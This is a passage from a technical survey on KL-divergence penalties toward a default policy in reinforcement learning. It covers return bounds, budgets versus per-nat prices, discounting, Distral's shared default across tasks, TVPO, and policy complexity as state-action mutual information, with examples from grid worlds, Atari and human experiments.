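Now let f be λ · (R − J(π₀)), where R is the return of the trajectory and λ is any positive number. Dividing by λ gives

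J(π) − J(π₀) ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) · log E_π₀[ exp( λ(R − J(π₀)) ) ]

The last term depends only on how the default's returns spread around their average. They are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which means roughly that large deviations are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right side is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest at λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, where

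J(π) − J(π₀) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

Returns between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition with σ = 1/2. A budget of 0.5 nats then limits the gain to 0.5. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which the range of returns already imposes. The limit grows with the square root of the budget, so each added nat raises it by less, and doubling it takes four times the budget.

Mroueh (2024) applies this inequality to language models in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and stresses that a better training algorithm cannot overcome the limit. The limit rises only if returns under the default policy have fatter tails, and very heavy tails can remove it. Mroueh and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) both note that earlier experiments had found gains proportional to the square root of the divergence, for reinforcement learning and for the simpler method of sampling several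 answers and keeping the best.

The inequality can be very loose when success is rare. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) gives a version that uses the variance of the default's returns and the width w of their range:

J(π) − J(π₀) ≤ √(2 · variance · KL) + (2/3) · w · KL

If the default policy earns a reward of 1 once in a million episodes and the budget is 0.01 nats, the sub-Gaussian limit with σ = 1/2 is 0.07 and the variance version is 0.007. The two-coin inequality gives the exact limit, 0.0016.

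With a penalty of α per nat, the best policy's divergence from the default is at most its gain in return divided by α. The gain is in turn at most σ√(2 · KL), so the gain can't exceed 2σ²/α and the divergence can't exceed 2σ²/α². A large α can therefore leave almost nothing to learn. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset that weakens exponentially as episodes get longer, unless α grows with the square of the number of steps. For 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, that could mean an α of 10,000. The best policy would then gain at most 0.5 over the default, on a return that can range from 0 to 100. The paper acknowledges that when α is this large, the default may be accurate enough without any data.

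### A price or a budget

A designer can either apply a penalty of α per nat of KL divergence from the default policy or set a KL budget. Mroueh shows that both lead to policies of the same form, the default reweighted by exp(reward/α). With a budget, α is whatever value makes the divergence equal the limit. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the same conversion for a budget on each decision. A designer can also look for the smallest divergence that achieves a required level of performance, which *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) treats as an equivalent problem.

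A fixed penalty and a fixed budget respond differently when the reward changes. Suppose again that the default brings about an event once in a million episodes, and that the event is now worth a reward of 1. With α = 0.1, the agent brings it about in 2% of episodes. At α = 0.072 it does so in about half of them, and at α = 0.05 in 99.8%. The probability passes one half when α is about equal to the reward divided by ln(1/p), so a designer who misjudges the reward by a factor of two can set α on the wrong side of that threshold. With a budget of 1 nat, the probability stays below 0.1 however large the reward is.

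The weakness of a budget is that the agent can concentrate it on a few prompts or steps. Mroueh's budget, for example, is an average over prompts. An average of 1 nat per prompt would let a model depart by 13.8 nats on 7% of prompts and copy the default on the rest. A departure of 13.8 nats is enough to make certain an answer that the default gives one time in a million. An agent can also use up an episode's budget in a single step. A separate cap on every step prevents that, but the total allowed then grows with the length of the episode. At 0.01 nats per step, a thousand steps can add up to 10 nats.

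### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, comparing the agent with the default still works, but it limits a different quantity:

E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ · KL(π ‖ π₀ in state sₜ) ] ≤ (gain in discounted return) / α

The inequality for rare events requires the undiscounted sum of per-step KL, which can be far larger than the discounted sum. At γ = 0.99, one nat at step 500 adds only 0.0066 nats to the discounted sum. An agent that departs from the default policy by 0.1 nats at every step of an endless task has a discounted total of 10 nats but an infinite trajectory KL.

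In their derivation, Tirumala and colleagues treat the trajectory KL and the discounted sum as equal. The two are equal only when γ = 1, and Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) state this condition for the same step in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Brown and colleagues always use γ = 1 when they train language models on human preferences, so the undiscounted limits apply there unchanged.

With a fixed penalty per nat, the agent gains nothing by postponing a departure from the default, since the reward for it shrinks at the same rate as the penalty. A discounted budget makes postponement useful. At γ = 0.99, an agent that copies the default for 262 steps can then depart from it by 13.8 nats while using less than 1 nat of its budget. That is enough to guarantee an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the default, though discounting has also shrunk the reward for it.

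Capping the divergence in every state at δ removes this loophole but gives only a weak limit on return. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for training several language models to work together, bounds the gain from an update by

A_max / (1−γ) · √(2δ)

where A_max is the largest amount by which one action can be better or worse than the reference policy's average in the same state. With γ = 0.99 and a cap of just 0.005 nats, the limit is ten times A_max.

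### Search and planning depth

All of these limits apply to the probabilities of actions and outcomes, not to the computation used to choose the actions. As with the numbered rooms, choosing between two actions that the default takes equally often adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, however long the agent searched before choosing.

An agent can search over many candidates while adding little divergence from its default policy. Suppose it draws n candidates from the default, scores them all and uses the best. Mroueh proves that the resulting divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, which is 5.9 for a thousand candidates and 12.8 for a million. Each doubling of n raises this bound by less than 0.7 nats. If the candidates are long plans but the agent carries out only the first move before planning again, the divergence depends only on the probabilities of that move. With two moves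 that are equally likely under the default, choosing among a million plans still adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) presents a theory that connects nats to search effort. An agent draws options at random from the default and accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility. If the acceptance probability is exp((U − U*)/α), where U is the option's utility and U* the highest possible, the accepted options follow the KL-penalised optimum exactly. In a simulation with a million options, the number the agent inspected before accepting one grew roughly in proportion to 1/α. It did not depend on the total number of options, as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

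For an agent that can only sample from the default policy and check each sample, a higher penalty on divergence means less search. The divergence is never more than the logarithm of the average number of draws, so a divergence of 10 nats takes at least 22,000 draws on average. This minimum applies only to such agents. A trained network may produce the same choices in one pass, and another agent may search far longer for the same result. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* nevertheless uses the divergence as a proxy for any resource, on the grounds that every resource must increase with the information processed. An earlier paper on the theory, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), left the relation to computing time and memory for future work.

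The penalty does discourage plans with many unusual steps. Suppose a plan earns a reward of 1 only when the agent completes it, and the default policy takes each required step with probability 0.1. At α = 0.04 and with no randomness in the environment, the agent completes a ten-step plan in 88% of episodes, an eleven-step plan in 42% and a twelve-step plan in 7%. The cutoff depends on how many steps depart from the default, not on how far ahead the agent looks. A thousand-step plan that departs from the default in only one step incurs the same penalty as a single unusual action.

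The cutoff also moves if the default learns from a planner. *GEM-MPC* (2026) plans ahead and trains a default on the planner's choices, then penalises a second policy for departing from that default. The second policy can therefore repeat what the planner found by looking many steps ahead without penalty. Bad plans do harm because the best value the second policy can reach depends on the default. The method therefore trains the default on an old plan only if the plan's estimated value compares well with what the default already achieves.

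Language models that reason in writing are a partial exception, because the penalty applies to each token of their reasoning. But the penalty favours the default's amount of reasoning, which may be large. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shortens a model's reasoning by discounting the reward for every reasoning token. A model that changed too fast could learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason, so the training adds a KL penalty towards a recent copy of the model.

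*POMRL* (2022) measures planning depth directly. It defines the effective planning horizon as 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor at which an agent with an imperfect model of its environment plans best. In its experiments, better prior knowledge of how the environment behaves lengthened this horizon, but that result does not show what a penalty on the policy would do.

An information penalty can shorten planning if it applies to the plan itself. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that imagines how it would act in every state of a maze. The model penalises the agent for each state where its intended actions differ from random ones, even if it never reaches that state. In a grid of four rooms, the best plans were precise for nearby states and for the doorways on the way to the goal, and close to random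 elsewhere.

Ho and colleagues tested the model by timing the first moves of 50 participants solving 50 mazes. The model's planning cost was the strongest of eight predictors, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 37.7. The next strongest, at 24.1, was the number of passes that a standard planning algorithm needs. The divergence of the first action alone, the predictor closest to an ordinary KL penalty, had no detectable effect (0.8, p = 0.36). This result fits poorly with models such as Wu and Sims's, in which reaction time rises with the divergence of the chosen action, although their default is the agent's average behaviour and the default here is uniform. The planning cost explained only about 12% of the variation between mazes in average first-move time.

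In a second experiment, the player's marker sometimes jumped to a random place in the maze. The 60 participants took longer to react when the model's plan for the new place differed more from its plan for the old one. This effect weakened considerably once the analysis included the distance of the jump, which was then the stronger predictor. Some of the delay may have been the time people needed to find the marker again.

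## One default policy shared across tasks: Distral and its analysis

The bounds above take the default policy as given. If an agent has several related tasks to learn, one can instead build the default from the behaviour those tasks share. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains a separate agent policy for each task and one shared default policy. A KL penalty keeps each agent policy near the default, while distillation trains the default to imitate the agent policies. Each agent is then penalised mainly for behaviour specific to its own task, and not for behaviour that every task needs.

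Distral was designed to make learning several tasks together faster and more stable. The usual approach is to share the weights of one neural network across the tasks, but the updates for different tasks can interfere with each other, or one task can dominate. Distral instead links the tasks through the policies learned for them.

### The joint objective

The n tasks have the same states and actions but can differ in their rewards and in how the environment responds. Distral maximises

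Σᵢ E_πᵢ [ Σₜ γᵗ ( Rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) − α · log( πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ) − η · log πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

over all the agent policies πᵢ and the shared default π₀. The coefficient α is the usual price per nat of divergence, and η is the reward for each nat of entropy. Teh and colleagues use the letter α for something else, the fraction α/(α+η), which is written w here. When w is 1, there is only a KL penalty. When w is 0, there is only an entropy bonus and nothing connects the tasks.

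For a fixed default, one can solve each task separately with a softened version of the usual equations, where Qᵢ is defined as before:

Vᵢ(s) = (α+η) · log Σₐ π₀(a|s)ʷ · exp( Qᵢ(s,a)/(α+η) )

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s)ʷ · exp( Qᵢ(s,a)/(α+η) )

With η = 0, these are the formulas for a single KL-regularised task. The entropy bonus flattens the default by raising its probabilities to the power w, and it makes the policy less sensitive to reward. Suppose again that the default chooses action B with probability 0.1, and that B has an advantage of 2. With α = 0.5 and no entropy bonus, the agent takes B with probability 0.86. Adding η = 0.5 lowers this to 0.71.

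The bonus also loosens the link between divergence and reward. If both actions are equally good, an agent with α = η = 0.5 still takes B a quarter of the time, which is 0.09 nats away from the default for no gain in return. Without discounting, the earlier bound becomes

KL(πᵢ ‖ π₀) ≤ ( gain in return + η · gain in entropy ) / α

so part of the divergence may be randomness that has nothing to do with the task.

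### The default as a centroid

Now fix the agent policies and look for the best default. The only part of the objective that depends on π₀ is

α · Σᵢ E_πᵢ [ Σₜ γᵗ · log π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This is the log-likelihood of the agents' actions under the default, so maximising it amounts to ordinary supervised learning on what the agents do. Distillation is therefore one half of optimising the joint objective. If dᵢ(s) is the discounted number of visits that agent i makes to state s, the solution is

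π₀(a|s) = Σᵢ dᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ dᵢ(s)

In a state that all the agents visit equally often, this is the plain average of their policies, which Teh and colleagues call the centroid.

Suppose eight agents pass through the same junction, where seven turn left and one turns right. The default turns left with probability 7/8. Each of the seven is penalised for diverging from the default by 0.13 nats, and the eighth for diverging by 2.08. No agent's divergence can exceed log 8, or 2.08 nats, here, because the default averages the eight policies and so gives every action at least an eighth of the probability that any one agent gives it. In a state that only one agent visits, the default copies that agent, so the divergence is zero however specialised its behaviour is.

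The average divergence that remains at the centroid measures how much the tasks differ. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026), a study of restoring electricity after outages, defines task similarity as essentially this quantity. However, its shared policy is a starting point for training, and agents incur no penalty for moving away from it.

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence gives a different centroid. *Distill What You Trust* (2026), on combining several teachers into one student model, shows that minimising the divergence from the student to the teachers gives the teachers' weighted geometric mean. If two policies take B with probabilities 0.01 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.26 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.09. A geometric default gives probability zero to any action that even one agent never takes. In Distral's penalty, it would prevent every agent from taking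 such actions, whereas Distral's average allows any action that at least one agent takes.

### How the penalty disappears

With a single task and no entropy bonus, the best default policy is a copy of the agent's policy. The KL divergence is then zero, and the objective is just the expected return. Teh and colleagues point out that optimising the two policies in turn works like a trust-region method, so the agent ends up with a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value.

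With an entropy bonus, the default still ends up copying the agent, but the policy does not become greedy. It converges to

π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s,a)/η )

In the two-action example with α = η = 0.5, the probability of B rises from 0.1 to 0.71, then to 0.92, and settles at 0.98. This final value does not depend on α, though the policy takes more rounds to reach it when α is larger.

The entropy bonus thus preserves some exploration, which Teh and colleagues consider essential when there are several tasks. Suppose one task is easy and the others rarely give rewards. The agent for the easy task solves it first, the default policy learns that solution, and the penalty pulls the other agents towards the same solution before they have found any rewards. If that solution is greedy, they may never find any without the bonus, which keeps them trying other actions.

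It does not restore the limit on task-specific control. After the collapse, the divergence from the default is zero even though the agent has learned the whole task. The remaining restriction is equivalent to a penalty of η per nat of divergence from a uniform default, and it applies equally to behaviour common to many tasks and behaviour specific to one.

With several tasks, the penalty lasts only where the tasks conflict. Suppose two agents share a state, one gets a reward of 2 for action A and the other gets 2 for action B, with α = 1 and no entropy bonus. The default settles at equal probabilities, and each agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.88, so its divergence from the default stays at 0.33 nats. If both agents get the reward for B instead, the default and both agents drift towards always taking B, as with a single task.

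### Two columns

The simplest implementation gives every agent policy and the default a separate neural network. Teh and colleagues also propose a two-column design modelled on the formula for the best policy. A shared column computes a score h(a|s) for each action, from which the default is calculated as π₀(a|s) ∝ exp(h(a|s)). A second column, one per task, computes a correction fᵢ(a|s), and the agent policy is

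πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp( w · h(a|s) + fᵢ(a|s)/(α+η) )

Both designs train all the policies at once by gradient ascent. In the two-column version, the shared column receives updates from the rewards of every task, plus a term that pulls the default towards the average of the agent policies. Whatever the shared column learns from one task immediately affects behaviour in all the others, whereas with separate networks, learning from one task affects the others only through the penalty. Very fast transfer can, however, prevent an agent from exploring its own task properly.

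### What the experiments found

The first test was a grid world of two rooms joined by a corridor, with a different random goal for each task. The agent received a reward of −0.1 for each step, −0.5 for running into a wall and 1 for reaching the goal. The experiment used only the KL penalty, with α = 0.2, so a nat of divergence carried the same penalty as two steps. The Distral agents learned faster and reached better policies than agents trained separately with the same softened equations.

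In the corridor, the default learned to keep moving in the direction of the last step, which was possible because the state included the previous action. A default conditioned only on location would have averaged the leftward and rightward journeys into a policy that turns back half the time. The previous action also gives some information about where the agent is heading, and a default with enough history may be able to infer the task.

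The larger experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person, three-dimensional environments. Teh and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were baselines built on A3C, a standard method in which many copies of an agent gather experience in parallel. One baseline trained a separate policy for each task, one trained a single policy on all tasks, and one used two columns without a KL penalty. The other four algorithms were versions of Distral, with one or two columns and with or without the entropy bonus. Each algorithm had 36 runs on each set of tasks, four for each of nine combinations of learning rate and regularisation strength.

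In the first set, eight mazes with fixed layouts, all four versions of Distral learned faster than the baselines and reached higher scores. The two-column versions learned faster than the one-column versions. The versions without an entropy bonus learned fastest but ended with lower scores than those with one, which Teh and colleagues attribute to too little exploration late in training. The baselines that shared a network were unstable, and some runs failed to learn or got worse after a good start. A larger share of Distral's 36 runs ended with good scores, so its advantage did not depend on a single lucky setting.

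They also let the default policies act on their own in the mazes. The defaults trained without an entropy bonus scored higher, probably because the bonus lets the agents move further from the default. Each maze had a fixed layout, so a default that recognised the maze from the camera image could in principle have learned the route through it. The agent would then have incurred no penalty for following that route.

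The second set had four navigation and memory tasks, such as carrying objects back to the start or finding a way through doors that open and close at random. The maps changed in every episode. Distral again scored higher than the baselines and was more stable, and the two-column versions did best.

Of the three sets of tasks, the eight laser-tag levels varied the most. The agent had to tag computer-controlled opponents. Some levels had fixed maps and others had newly generated ones, and some required the agent to jump. Distral clearly outperformed a single policy trained on all levels, but it was not significantly better than the best baseline, A3C trained separately on each level. The one-column versions of Distral did better than the two-column ones, especially early on, because they could learn the features of each level separately. A shared default seems to help less when the tasks have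 less in common, although the three sets also differed in other ways.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a shared default can restrict an agent. In the versions with only a KL penalty, α was between 0.0003 and 0.003, and in those with an entropy bonus it was half that. At 0.003, each extra unit of discounted return can offset the penalty for up to 333 nats of discounted divergence. The default affected what the agents tried first, but a penalty this small could rarely have stopped them from taking actions that earned reward.

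### What makes a default good for a family of tasks

Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, study when a default policy speeds up learning compared with a uniform one. They analyse an idealised learner that has a separate parameter for every action in every state and uses the exact gradient.

Let k be the number of actions and p the probability that the default gives to the optimal action in some state. The total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, is then 1 − p. The analysis depends on the factor

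κ = 2kp / (2kp − 1)

For a given penalty coefficient, the bound on the gap between the learner's final return and the best return is proportional to the average of κ over states. The bound on the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to the square of that average. A uniform default has p = 1/k and therefore κ = 2, so a default that picks the optimal action more often than chance improves both bounds. If p is 1/(2k) or less, there is no guarantee.

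Even a perfect default reduces the bound on updates by less than a factor of four. It lowers κ to 1.33 with two actions and to 1.07 with eight, which reduces the bound by factors of 2.25 and 3.5. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are modest and suggest that larger ones may require stronger assumptions about what the tasks share. Also starting the agent at the default could help more, because the bound then falls towards zero as the default approaches the optimal policy.

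Their theory also reverses Distral's divergence to KL(π₀ ‖ π) and averages it over all states, including those the agent never visits. This penalises the agent for dropping actions the default takes. If the default takes A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, an agent that always takes B has a divergence of 2.30 nats in Distral's direction and an infinite one in theirs. An agent that sometimes takes an action the default never takes has an infinite divergence in Distral's direction, but a finite one in theirs as long as it gives some probability to every action the default takes. The earlier limits on rare events therefore do not apply to their penalty.

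For a family of tasks, they look for the default with the smallest average total variation distance to the tasks' optimal policies. If each optimal policy is deterministic, this default is a majority vote: in each state, it takes the action that is optimal in the most tasks. That action is optimal in at least 1/k of the tasks, so on average the majority vote is at least as close to the optimal policies as a uniform default. But in a task where the majority is wrong, p is zero and the single-task bound gives no guarantee. A default that is close to the optimal policies on average can therefore still hinder some tasks.

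Moskovitz and colleagues state that the majority vote also minimises the average KL divergence, in either direction, but this is true only where all the tasks agree. If two tasks out of three require turning left and the third requires turning right, a default that always turns left has infinite divergence from the third task's policy. In Distral's direction, the default that minimises the average divergence is the mixture of the three policies, which turns left with probability 2/3 and has an average divergence of 0.64 nats.

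### Total variation policy optimisation

Moskovitz and colleagues turn the majority vote into an algorithm, total variation policy optimisation (TVPO). It draws a task, trains an agent on it with a penalty towards the current default, and records which action the trained agent prefers in each state. From these records it keeps ξ(s,a), the fraction of tasks so far in which a was the preferred action in state s. After k tasks, the new default is

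π₀(a|s) ∝ exp( ξ(s,a)/β(k) )

where k now counts tasks and β(k) is a temperature that falls as their number grows. The experiments used β(k) = exp(−k/10). With two actions and perfect agreement among the tasks, the default gives the agreed action a probability of 0.75 after one task and 0.84 after five. The caution is deliberate, since a default that committed itself after one or two tasks could mislead the agent on the next.

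As more tasks are added, the default approaches the strict majority vote. If 30 tasks split two to one in some state, the default gives the minority action a probability of about 0.001. Under Distral's penalty, a policy that always takes that action would then diverge from the default by 6.7 nats, compared with 1.1 nats from the mixture. A majority default therefore restricts agents with unusual tasks much more than the mixture does.

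They tested TVPO on a small tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each node. Only four leaves could have a reward, and the ones that did changed from task to task. The agent had to make the same four choices in every task to reach the part of the tree with these leaves, which happens in one episode out of 16 if it chooses at random. They ran each method 20 times, and each run had five tasks of 80,000 steps.

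TVPO solved the tasks more consistently than Distral, two other methods with learned defaults, and methods with a fixed default or none. After five tasks, its default strongly favoured the correct first move and was close to uniform at the node where the tasks diverged. The other learned defaults were closer to uniform at the first move. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the other methods training the default from the start of each task, when the agent still behaves almost at random, whereas TVPO trains it only after the agent has solved the task.

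To check this, Moskovitz and colleagues took one of the KL methods and delayed the default's training within each task. Performance improved with longer delays, then dropped slightly when too few updates remained. The delay helps, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the majority vote, TVPO's other difference. The environment was also tiny, with two actions and a separate table entry for each state, and they leave larger problems to future work.

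### Replacing the divergence or the shared policy

The KL divergence treats any two different actions as equally different. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (Le and Ta, 2023) replaces it with an optimal-transport distance, which measures how far the states and actions in one agent's trajectory would have to move to match another's. An agent receives a bonus of up to 0.1 per step for being close to where other agents go. The method compares each agent with a randomly chosen agent from another task. It has no shared policy, because measuring the distance to one would require running that policy in the environment.

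They tested the method in three grid worlds. In one, all agents pass through the same long zigzag corridor. In another, the goals lie in different parts of a maze. The third is two unconnected mazes, so the agents have little to share. The table shows average returns over six runs.

| Environment | Trained separately | Distral | Optimal transport | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag corridor | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
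| Maze | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Separated mazes | −7.6 | −4.6 | −3.0 | −2.2 |

Distral did better in the corridor and optimal transport did better in the separated mazes, but both methods had standard deviations between 1.1 and 2.2, so neither difference is reliable. In the ordinary maze, sharing hardly helped, and all three methods stayed far below the optimum.

More recent work has kept parts of Distral's structure for other purposes. *FedHPD* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lets agents with different neural networks learn together without revealing their internal workings. A server periodically averages the agents' action probabilities on a common set of states, and each agent takes a step that reduces its KL divergence from the average. But all the agents face copies of the same task, so the average contains the solution once they have found it. The penalty limits how much the agents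 differ, but not how much each learns about the task. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts its method with Distral for a similar reason: it applies the KL penalty between two policies that learn different parts of the reward within a single task.

Developers of language models often train several specialists from one model and then distil them into a single student. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this with six specialists. The student starts from the average of the weights of the original model and the specialists, and a frozen copy of this starting point serves as an additional teacher that keeps the student near that point, "much like a KL penalty". The student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average improvement over the original model, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. Unlike in Distral, the specialists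 train without any penalty for leaving the shared model. Liang and colleagues found that earlier methods of combining specialists fall short when the specialists have drifted far from the original model. Distral's penalty counteracts such drift during training.

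## Policy complexity measured as information between states and actions

Distral's default averages the policies of several agents within each state. Averaging a single agent's policy over all the states it visits gives a default with the same action probabilities in every state, so the divergence penalises the agent for behaving differently in different states. With the best default of this kind, the expected divergence per step equals the policy complexity, which is the mutual information between states and actions.

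### The best default that ignores the state

Let p(s) be the fraction of steps that the agent spends in state s, and let ρ(a) be any default that ignores the state. The agent's average action distribution is

m(a) = Σₛ p(s) · π(a|s)

The log ratio in the penalty splits into two parts, log(π/ρ) = log(π/m) + log(m/ρ). Averaging both over the states and the agent's own actions gives

Σₛ p(s) · KL(π ‖ ρ in state s) = I(S;A) + KL(m ‖ ρ)

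where

I(S;A) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) · log [ π(a|s) / m(a) ]

is the mutual information. It does not depend on ρ, and KL(m ‖ ρ) is zero only when ρ equals m. The best default is therefore m, and the divergence that remains is I(S;A). In the earlier two-action example, the penalty for always taking B comes entirely from KL(m ‖ ρ).

*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) shows that the identity also holds for long, discounted tasks if p(s) gives less weight to later visits. Conditioning the default policy on the state but not the goal, or on recent actions but not the state, gives related measures.

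### Fitting the policy and the default in turn

Suppose the agent makes one decision in each state and p(s) is fixed. For a given default, the best policy is the familiar one, and for a given policy, the best default is the average:

π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

ρ(a) = Σₛ p(s) · π(a|s)

Neither step can lower the objective, so the two can be alternated until the results stop changing. This procedure is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists use to find how far a message can be compressed for a given amount of error. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that if the agent starts by choosing evenly among k actions, the average shortfall over M rounds is at most α · log k / M. With four actions and α = 0.5, this bound is about 0.07 after ten rounds.

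A fitted default can eliminate an action. Suppose the agent is in a common state 90% of the time, where action A is correct, and in a rare state 10% of the time, where B is correct. A correct action is worth 1, and α is 0.5. With a uniform default, the agent takes B in the rare state with probability 0.88. But it rarely takes B overall, so the refitted default gives B a probability of only 0.20. In the next three rounds, the agent takes B in the rare state with probability 0.64, 0.43 and 0.30, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. In the limit, the policy takes A in both states, earns 0.9 on average and incurs no penalty.

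This happens whenever α is above 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. At α = 0.25, the agent picks the right action in the rare state 84% of the time. With a fitted default, the KL penalty on an action therefore grows as the agent uses it less, and is zero for an action the agent always takes in every state.

### The reward–complexity curve

With four equally likely states, each with its own correct action worth 1, the best default is uniform by symmetry and stays uniform. An agent that is always right has to distinguish all four states, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At α = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the correct action by e², so the agent is right with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 3), or 71%, and uses 0.68 bits (0.47 nats).

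| Penalty coefficient α | Chance of the correct action | Policy complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.62 |
| Near zero | 1 | 2 |

These points lie on the reward–complexity curve, which gives the highest average reward possible at each level of policy complexity. If complexity is measured in nats, the slope of the curve at each point is α, so the agent stops using more information when another nat would add less reward than the penalty for it. The curve flattens as complexity increases. The first 0.68 bits raise the agent's accuracy by 46 percentage points, and the remaining 1.32 bits add only 29.

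Many policies fall below the curve. For example, an agent could learn which pair of states it is in and guess between the two correct actions for that pair. This policy uses 1 bit and is right half the time. The best policy that uses 1 bit is right 81% of the time, because in every state it favours the correct action and spreads its errors evenly over the other actions.

### From mazes to Atari games

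Tishby and Polani (2011) extended this trade-off from single decisions to sequences in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*. They added up the information an agent would need from the present onwards, which they called the information-to-go, and combined the Blahut–Arimoto steps with the recursive equations of dynamic programming. In a maze where each step had a reward of −1, a heavy penalty on information produced something close to a random walk, which eventually reached the goal. As the penalty shrank, the routes became shorter and more precise. With almost no penalty, the method still produced the policy that needed the least information among those with the highest reward.

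Information-to-go is a broader measure than policy complexity because it also counts how far the environment's response to each action departs from a fixed distribution over states, assumed to be uniform. An agent that always takes the same action has zero policy complexity, but its information-to-go grows with every predictable state transition.

In *Trading Value and Information in MDPs*, Rubin, Shamir and Tishby (2012) used a fixed default policy, which is a special case of Leibfried and Grau-Moya's equations. The bounded-rationality theory of Ortega, Braun and colleagues also penalises departures from a given default. In *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019) started from that objective and optimised the default as well.

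Their agent learns Q with a neural network and keeps a running average of its own policy as the default. It samples from this default when it explores, so it tries generally useful actions more often. They trained it on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each and compared it with DQN, a standard method without a penalty, and with soft Q-learning, which has a uniform default. Scores are percentages of the gap between random play and human play.

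| | DQN | Soft Q-learning (uniform default) | Fitted default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best scores | 356 | 389 | 413 |
| Games with the highest score | 3 | 5 | 11 |

The agent with the fitted default reached soft Q-learning's final median score in about half as many steps. Better exploration explains only part of the gain. When Grau-Moya and colleagues let soft Q-learning explore with the average action distribution too, on eight of the games, it improved slightly but remained behind.

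Training lowers α as the errors in Q shrink, so that the penalty does not limit the final score. The default policy therefore guides learning early and restricts the finished policy much less, so these results do not show that simple policies play Atari well.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also acknowledge that their method might fail when an action is useful only once and usually brings a large negative reward. The default policy may make the action so improbable that the agent never discovers its use. They suggest mixing some uniform exploration into the agent's behaviour. The same effect occurs in the rare state of the two-state example, though there the agent gives up B even when it knows the rewards.

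Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared a fitted default with soft actor-critic, whose default is implicitly uniform, on simulated robots with continuous actions. The fitted default did better on the simpler robots and on a four-legged one called Ant, but not on every complex robot. They note that pulling the agent towards its past actions does not help if the best actions are different.

The theory is also less complete for sequences than for single decisions. The default depends on the policy in every state, so one cannot improve the policy in each state separately, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the alternating steps converge when the values of the next states are held fixed. They do not prove convergence for the whole procedure, which also updates those values, although it converged in their grid world.

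### Policy compression in people

If people face a similar limit and fail to take full account of a situation, they should drift towards the actions they take most often elsewhere. A learner that treats each situation separately would show no such preference in its errors.

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman tested this with 200 people recruited online. On each trial, participants saw one of three images and had up to two seconds to press one of three keys. Each of three tasks compared two conditions with the same average and maximum rewards for the available choices.

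In one task, three images appeared equally often in one condition, and one of them appeared 60% of the time in the other. When people made mistakes on the two rarer images, they tended to press the key that was correct for the common image, as the theory predicts, even though the other wrong key was just as likely to be rewarded. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two images. Policy complexity was about the same in both conditions, but people earned more when one image was common.

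In another task, two of the images had two equally good keys, one of which was also correct for the third image. People preferred the shared key, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. They earned more with a less complex policy, and responded faster, than when every image had its own key.

The last task halved the time limit to one second, and two of the images had the same correct key. Under time pressure, policy complexity and reward each fell by about half a standard deviation. People also pressed the shared key more often for the image where it was wrong, but their errors on the other two images did not change significantly. A general increase in random mistakes would not produce this pattern.

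The bias could also explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action regardless of its results. Repeating what usually works can be the best available policy for someone with little capacity to take the situation into account. In the first task, participants with less complex policies had a stronger bias, but the correlation was weak (−0.18). A habit of pressing the most-used key could produce much of the same behaviour, so the bias alone does not show that people make the best possible trade-off.

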